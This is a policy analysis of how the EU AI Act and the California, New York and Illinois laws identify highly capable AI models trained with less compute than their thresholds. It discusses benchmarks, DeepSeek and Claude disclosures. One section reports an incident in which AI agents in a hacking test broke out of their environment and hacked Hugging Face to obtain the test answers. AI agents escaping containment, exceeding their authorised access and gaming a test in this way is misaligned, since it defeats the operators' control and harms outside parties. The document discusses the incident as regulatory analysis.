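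*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach. It deals with risks, such as bias, that become important when many people use a model. It treats the number of users as a possible key indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. However, a risk counts as systemic under the Act only if it comes specifically from a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities, according to the definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The developer of a popular but mediocre model could therefore argue that it has no such capabilities and so can't pose a systemic risk, however many people use it.

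### How a designation would work

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Safeguards don't support this argument, because they reduce a risk without showing that the model never posed it. The duties for models with systemic risk apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it.

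For a model below the threshold, the Commission starts the designation process, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission is free to ignore an alert. Under Article 90, the panel can send one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. For designations, Article 52 refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. A high benchmark score alone would apparently not be enough for such an alert, although the Commission could still act on the score without one.

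Article 52 does not explicitly give the developer a chance to object before a designation, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a company to be heard before an EU authority takes a decision against it. The Commission would also carry the burden of proof, whereas above the threshold the developer carries it.

A developer whose model is designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait six months from that decision before asking again. Under the Article 3 test, the release of much better models by other companies ought to count as a new reason, so an unchanged model might leave the category within a year or so.

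Article 52(1) also lets the Commission designate models with systemic risk that it discovers without having been notified. This power seems designed for developers that hide a large training run. The provision granting a right to reassessment does not mention these designations.

Finding candidates could be difficult because developers below the threshold do not have to report their benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to catch companies that understate it. The same check would also find companies that reported their compute honestly and used it efficiently, which a performance-equivalence clause is meant to cover.

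The Commission may know least about open models. A developer that releases its model under a free licence, with public parameters, does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It loses both exemptions if its model has systemic risk, but the Commission might want the documentation to decide whether the model has such risk.

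### Guidelines, studies and an unchanged threshold

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count compute and how to contest the presumption above the threshold, but they give no method for identifying models below it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* observes that the Commission offered indicative criteria for systemic risk rather than an exhaustive list or methodology.

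*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry lobbying submission, also argues against relying fully on benchmarks. It says this would create legal uncertainty because benchmarks quickly become too easy and lack standard procedures. It supports compute as an imperfect measure for now and asks for a capability test as an optional alternative.

In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced six studies from its Joint Research Centre, including the ones on compute and reach. The research ran from September 2024 to June 2025, and its findings informed the July guidelines. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

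Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, came closest to a usable test. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They combined the results using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, a model's score is 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH Level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25. Subtracting 5.25 puts the average model at about 0.

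This one number accounted for 69% of the variation in the results. A regulator would set a threshold by choosing a reference model and using its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration and left the actual choice to the authorities.

To save money, weak models would not have to take every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded immediately, and so would one that did badly on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, which could include longer programming and machine-learning tasks. The researchers recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months so that the category keeps up with the most advanced models. If a developer reported a low score and the regulator got a much higher one by the same method, the regulator's score would count.

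The ranking held up fairly well when the researchers changed the inputs. They measured the agreement between the old and new rankings on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Leaving out any one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93. Adding large random errors to the results, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, gave about 0.8. The order of models far apart in the ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but a model close to the reference could end up above or below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and leave open whether the method would suit legal classification.

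The Commission could give such a test legal force. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 52(4) allows it to amend the criteria in Annex XIII by the same means. The Commission does not seem to have treated this as urgent. In February, Bertuzzi's (2026) *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reported that, according to an internal document, the criteria for designating models had moved down the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* added that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The consolidated text of late July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

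The Commission had probably designated no model below the threshold by December 2026. Its published guidance mentions no such designation, and nothing in it supports an unofficial website's claim of three designations in May 2026. The clearest evidence would be the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, but the article sets no deadline for the first list and allows the Commission to protect trade secrets.

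### DeepSeek as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the Commission an obvious candidate early on. It released its V3 model in December 2024, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to DeepSeek, it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and its pre-training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters for models of this kind, so the usual formula gives

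6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold. If the stages after pre-training accounted for about 20% of R1's total training compute, as Erben and colleagues report, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 operations to train. Compute used to generate private training data would also count, but reaching the threshold would have required almost 6 × 10^24 operations of it, more than all of the training.

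Hobbhahn and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison with models above the threshold. The compute figures for the other three models are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
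| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

V3 did better overall than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B with less than a tenth of the compute of either. Under the recital's test, it was clearly equivalent to models above the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, also below the threshold, was probably equivalent too, though its lead over GPT-4o is small enough to be noise.

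V3 does less well on the Article 3 test because it scored well below the most advanced models in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini (3.11) and o1-preview (2.79). Hobbhahn and colleagues note that by July 2025 o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. With a reference at that level, V3 would have gone from covered to exempt within half a year without any change to the model.

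R1 was a stronger candidate, but the study's figures for it are unusable because, as the researchers acknowledge, it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Its combined score was −2.66, third from the bottom. On GPQA Diamond it scored 7.1%, whereas DeepSeek reported 71.5%, almost the same as o1-preview's 71.7% in the study. An official test with the same token limit would have exempted one of the most capable models in the world. With a working test, R1 would probably have met the tests in both Article 3 and the recital in January 2025, but by the end of 2026 it would meet only the recital's.

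In the spring of 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably exceeded the threshold, but that DeepSeek had reached "frontier capabilities" with less compute. Regnier pointed out that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could designate a model based on its capabilities. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek.

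The large number of models above the threshold was a reason to raise it, but DeepSeek's efficiency was a reason to lower it. Designating only one efficient model would have avoided this conflict. But the Commission left the threshold unchanged and, as far as its published guidance shows, did not designate V3 or R1.

By then the Act's transitional rules had made a designation less useful. A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 does not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so V3 and R1 count as one, and later versions based on the same run can share the extra time. If the Commission had designated them in 2025, DeepSeek would have had about two years before the duties applied. When the duties do apply, V3 will be more than two and a half years old, and DeepSeek could argue under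 the Article 3 test that it falls far short of the most advanced models. A new DeepSeek model with its own pre-training run would not get the extra time and would be a better test of the power.

### Why the Commission has not used the power

The Commission has not publicly explained why it hasn't designated a model. Several possible reasons have some documentary support, but connecting any of them to the lack of designations requires inference.

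The lack of an agreed method is the best-supported explanation for the Commission's inaction. The guidelines contain no method, the Joint Research Centre's proposal is not official, and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had decided to postpone further work on the criteria. But Annex XIII already gives the Commission enough authority to act without a formula. R1 performed about as well as the leading models when it was new, and the Commission could have said so without deciding exactly where the boundary lay. The lack of a method therefore explains caution about borderline models better than it explains inaction on R1.

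The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. If it had designated a model before then, the company could have ignored the resulting duties without a fine. The Commission had also said it would spend the first year on technical discussions to help developers comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to enforce the duties for only four months, and it may need information from a developer before designating a model,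 so its record so far is weak evidence that it will never use the power to designate.

The Commission may have had enough work with models above the threshold. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. Most of the leading American models are probably above it, so a designation would mainly add efficient models from smaller or Chinese companies. The AI Office's capacity is also a concern. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Erben and colleagues' case for a higher threshold is weaker if the Commission is too busy to designate the models that a higher threshold would miss.

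This explanation will also become less convincing as training becomes more efficient. The 2026 Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations may still have been above the European threshold, but a few more years of similar progress could put leading models below it. The Commission would then have to lower the threshold or start designating models.

It is plausible that the Commission fears litigation, but there is no direct evidence that it does. A designated company could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and it would have several arguments. The Act describes the reference model in two ways, Annex XIII does not weight its criteria, and benchmark results depend on how the tester runs them. Companies have gone to court over much simpler tests. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users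 in the EU, and Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations. Both lost in the General Court in 2025, which should reassure the Commission a little, but counting users is easier than showing that one model is equivalent to another.

Politics could also have contributed. Pinsent Masons describes pressure from the American government, and from a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for the Commission to reduce the burden on technology companies in early 2025. The Commission's president had promised to cut red tape. Designating a free Chinese model that European companies were starting to build on would have been an awkward first use of the power. This does not show that political pressure stopped a designation officials wanted to make. The delays in choosing a method and beginning enforcement would probably have been enough on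 their own to prevent one.

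## What later American laws use instead, and which models they miss

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most capable AI models, and none contains a performance-equivalence clause. All three use SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

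### The three state definitions

After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the law's three main definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. None of the definitions refers to how well a model performs.

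The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a series of updates can bring a model over the threshold. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and spends another 2 × 10^25 on an updated version a year later. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model, although the first release was not. If a company trains a student model from scratch on a larger model's outputs, the student has its own total, and the definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model.

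The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to an equivalence clause. Like the final SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a smaller model distilled from one of these if its own compute cost more than $5 million, and it defined distillation as producing a model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The law's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models and adopted California's language. Illinois's law, SB 315, also matches California's language.

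### The bills of 2026

The main bill in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Maldonado notes that the draft used California's threshold. It became the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Public debate about the Act has focused on its licensed outside evaluators and its effect on state laws, and there is no sign that its sponsors added an equivalence clause.

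In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This test is based on danger, so a model could perform as well as a much larger one without meeting it. The reported provisions do not include an equivalence clause.

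Both federal bills would override the three state laws on frontier models. If Congress passed one of them with a fixed threshold of 10^26, the states could no longer close the gap by changing their own definitions. Hashim also criticises Anthropic's draft as rigid, because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic has since promised to revise the wording on state laws.

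A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. That description suggests the proposal would apply based on company size, and nothing in it suggests that models would be compared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a Massachusetts bill alongside the laws of California, New York and Illinois as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. As far as public accounts show, that consensus doesn't include covering smaller models that perform as well as larger ones.

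### How the substitutes treat a smaller model

These laws and bills use other devices to keep their coverage reasonable, and each device treats a capable smaller model differently.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million by September. The revenue test applies only in combination with the compute test, so it can't bring in a smaller model. But it is more durable than a cost floor, because cheaper training doesn't reduce a company's revenue. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. New York's original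 cost floor would have exempted the cheaper model even if a large company had trained it.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of a developer's resources. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has not sold anything yet is not a large frontier developer under SB 53, even if it trains a model with 10^27 operations.

Periodic review is SB 53's way of keeping the definitions current. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them so that they apply to models and developers "at the frontier". It could in principle recommend an equivalence clause, but the law also lists what it must consider:

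- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, aligning with any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and governments;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them;
- how simple it is to determine whether the law covers a model or developer;
- whether outsiders can verify this.

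A clause based on tested performance does badly on early notice and simplicity. It may do better than a compute threshold on verification, because outsiders can run benchmarks on any model they can use but can only estimate its training compute. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

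The department can only advise, so the legislature has to pass a new law for each change, which is slow. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. SB 1047's final text had gone further and let an agency change the compute threshold. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. If legislators acted on its first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. Over those 19 months, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 6-fold if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about 17-fold if it grows sixfold each year.

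*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. That choice is harder to correct later when every change needs a vote.

New York's original rule on distilled models was the only one of these approaches aimed at small, capable models. It covered models that were distilled from a large model and performed similarly to it. At Denain and Wu's prices, the rule's $5 million minimum would have bought between 9 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 operations, so it could have covered models trained with far less than 10^26. But it would have missed an equally good model trained without a teacher. It would also have missed a model distilled from another distilled model, because the teacher had to exceed both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost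 minimum.

To know whether the rule applied, a company would also have needed to know how much compute a rival had used to train the teacher model. Anyone who had distilled one of the leading Claude models in 2026 might reasonably have assumed, perhaps wrongly, that it was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A legislature could instead apply duties to all of a developer's models once one of them exceeds the threshold. SB 53 seems to have worked more like this before its last amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September text, lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes that narrowed the bill. A developer-wide rule covers efficient models without comparing them to larger ones, but only if the developer also trains a model above the threshold. It also covers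 small, weak models, unless the duties vary with the risk.

### The Claude models below 10^26

In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN quotes the company as saying that in many cases they "used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figure already includes post-training, which SB 53 also counts, so post-training would not bring the models above the law's threshold.

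The statement is consistent with some Claude models being above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above it, and probably Opus 5.5, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 are below it. Nesov had previously estimated that the early Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The size of that correction shows that even outsiders who study a closed model closely can tell little about its training compute.

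Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an earlier warning, because its training compute was probably well below the threshold. *Boiler Wrecks* puts it just under 10^26 operations, but that doesn't fit well with the model's cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. At Denain and Wu's prices, $30 million would buy between 5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

A developer's duties under SB 53 for such a model depend on whether it has also trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. If it has not, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. The table shows the duties that apply to a capable model below the threshold, assuming its developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has trained at least one model above the threshold.

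| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it apply to the smaller model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No, the framework need cover only frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report on release | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
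| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Encouraged but not required |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No, the rule concerns risk from frontier models |
| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers | The company has this duty regardless |
| Protect employees who report dangers or violations | All frontier developers | Only for reports of violations |
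| Provide an anonymous channel for internal reports | Large frontier developers | The company must have one regardless |

SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk", but it defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a frontier model. This part of the law would therefore not protect an employee who warned the attorney general that a model below the threshold could help someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 would protect the same employee for reporting that the company had broken the law's own requirements, and other California laws might also offer protection.

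A company can also use a large model without publishing a transparency report on it. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house as a teacher, and sells only a student trained with 5 × 10^25. The company's framework and its summaries of internal use must cover the large model, but the company never has to publish a transparency report, because it releases no frontier model. An equivalence clause would probably require one for the student.

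A company may voluntarily publish the same information about all its models, and SB 53 accepts the system cards (documents describing a model and its safety tests) that developers often release. The gap matters most when a company prefers not to publish or publishes something misleading.

The danger from models in this gap is harder to estimate. Nesov argues that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the improved training methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need roughly 10^26 operations to match it, and the threshold would only just cover such a model. Another year of similar progress would put the compute needed for a model like Fable 5.0 below the threshold.

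### The incident at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, AI agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the Assembly in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53.

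He was referring to the seriousness of the incident, not to training compute. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the three state laws define a reportable incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the incident may have met some of these conditions but doubt that it met all.

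The compute threshold could separately have exempted OpenAI from reporting the incident. SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves at least one frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. If neither model passed that threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident under SB 53 even if people had died.

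An equivalence clause with a 2024 reference date would almost certainly have covered both models, but it would not have changed the definition of a reportable incident. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is possible, since its safety duties went further than SB 53's, but its final version had the same compute threshold and also a cost floor.

Arnold and Llerena propose widening the categories of incident, and argue that a law can cover more events when each report is a small burden. Much the same applies to models. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information, so including an unremarkable model adds fairly little burden. The case for a narrow definition of covered models is stronger when a law requires expensive outside evaluations, as several of the 2026 bills would.

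### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic prefers the lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which it has recommended since June 2026. Its disclosure about Claude supports that recommendation, and the change would cover Anthropic's own models. The change would probably burden Anthropic less than it would a newcomer, because Anthropic already publishes safety information and employs people to produce it.

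David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Rules meant for those models would then reach smaller companies and independent developers, who would absorb the costs less easily than established laboratories.

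Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakened the first part of this argument. If some models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of them. Even Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is less than a third of the figure Sacks used. A threshold of 10^25 would also cover some older and weaker models, but it is not as far below the leading ones as Sacks suggested.

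Applying the threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, would address his concern about small companies. Many start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but few have $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups below that revenue would not have the expensive duties, however much compute they used.

This answer is complete only if the law exempts smaller companies altogether, and SB 53 doesn't. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short report on each frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. If California lowered the law's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 without changing anything else, a start-up above the new threshold would take on these lighter duties. Sacks would be right that the law reached start-ups, though the burden would be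 small for a company that could afford the training run.

California legislators have since taken up the lower threshold. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced expert recommendations that included state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and after release, and emergency powers to shut models down. On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as SB 53 with stronger enforcement, evaluators working inside the companies and a threshold of 10^25. Mowshowitz supports the bill and says its meaningful restrictions fall only on the leading laboratories. A test of company size would matter more under AB 1 than under SB 53 because AB 1 imposes heavier duties.

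AB 1 would also bypass the slow review process, since legislators introduced it before the Department of Technology's first report was due. The state website California Agency Reports lists the deadline as 1 January 2027.

### The rules applied to three models

A lower threshold and an equivalence clause would often cover the same models. Three invented examples from 2026 show where they differ.

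The first is a leading model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations by a company that has $10 billion in revenue and has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The second is a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, using typical methods, by a start-up with $20 million in revenue. The third is an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations by distilling another company's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The open model's developer has $2 billion in revenue but has never trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

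Ho and colleagues' index allows a rough comparison of these models with the reference. The reference score for a model trained with 10^26 operations is 1.93 using GPT-4o's 2024 methods and about 2.52 using typical 2026 methods. Suppose the leading model scores 2.9. The start-up's model would score about 2.20, and the distilled model would score about 2.02 without its teacher. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training on detailed explanations improves a model as much as using ten times the compute. If distillation helps as much, the distilled model would score about 2.40.

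In the table, "light" means the duties SB 53 imposes on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and "full" means the duties it imposes on large frontier developers. New York's original law did not use that revenue test, so its row shows only whether its duties would apply to the model.

| Rule | Leading model, 6 × 10^25 | Start-up's model, 1.5 × 10^25 | Distilled open model, 5 × 10^24 |
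|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26, as in SB 53 | None for this model | None | None |
| Threshold of 10^26, with duties for all of a covered developer's models | Full | None | None |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if its developer has spent over $100 million on training such models |
| Threshold of 10^25 | Full | Light | None |
| Threshold of 10^26 plus an equivalence clause dated 2024 | Full | Light | Full |
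| Threshold of 10^26 plus an equivalence clause dated in the year of release | Full | None | None |

The lower threshold and the clause dated 2024 agree on both the leading model and the start-up's model, so critics who worry about start-ups have as much reason to oppose one rule as the other. The threshold also gives early notice for both models, which a clause based on tested performance does not.

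Of the two rules, only the equivalence clause covers the distilled model, because that model scores well. The clause leaves out a weaker model trained with the same compute. A legislature using compute alone would have to set the threshold below 5 × 10^24 operations to cover the distilled model. A revenue test would make this lower threshold less harmful to start-ups, but large companies would have to report on many models that nobody considers advanced.

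The omission is more serious because the distilled model is open, and testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Yet if a start-up with little revenue released it, neither the lower threshold nor the clause would impose the full duties, including the risk assessment, because the revenue test that answers Sacks exempts small companies. New York's original law would usually have exempted the model too, since few small companies could have spent the $100 million required for the law to apply. None of these rules does much about open models that are already public, or about developers abroad that a state can't easily reach. Wiener told Mission Local that countless open models are already available and that many come from overseas.

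If efficiency triples each year, a developer with equally good methods could match the leading model with 10^25 operations after about 20 months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this would take one year. A lower threshold of 10^25 would then miss new models as good as the ones that prompted legislators to adopt it. The clause dated 2024 would still cover them, along with a rapidly growing number of less capable models.

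A clause that compares each model with a reference score for its year of release would cover only the leading model, the one SB 53's critics most want to include. It would exempt the start-up without a revenue test, as long as the start-up's methods were no better than typical. But somebody would have to estimate a new reference score every year, and the distilled model would still not be covered, even though it performs better than the 2024 reference.
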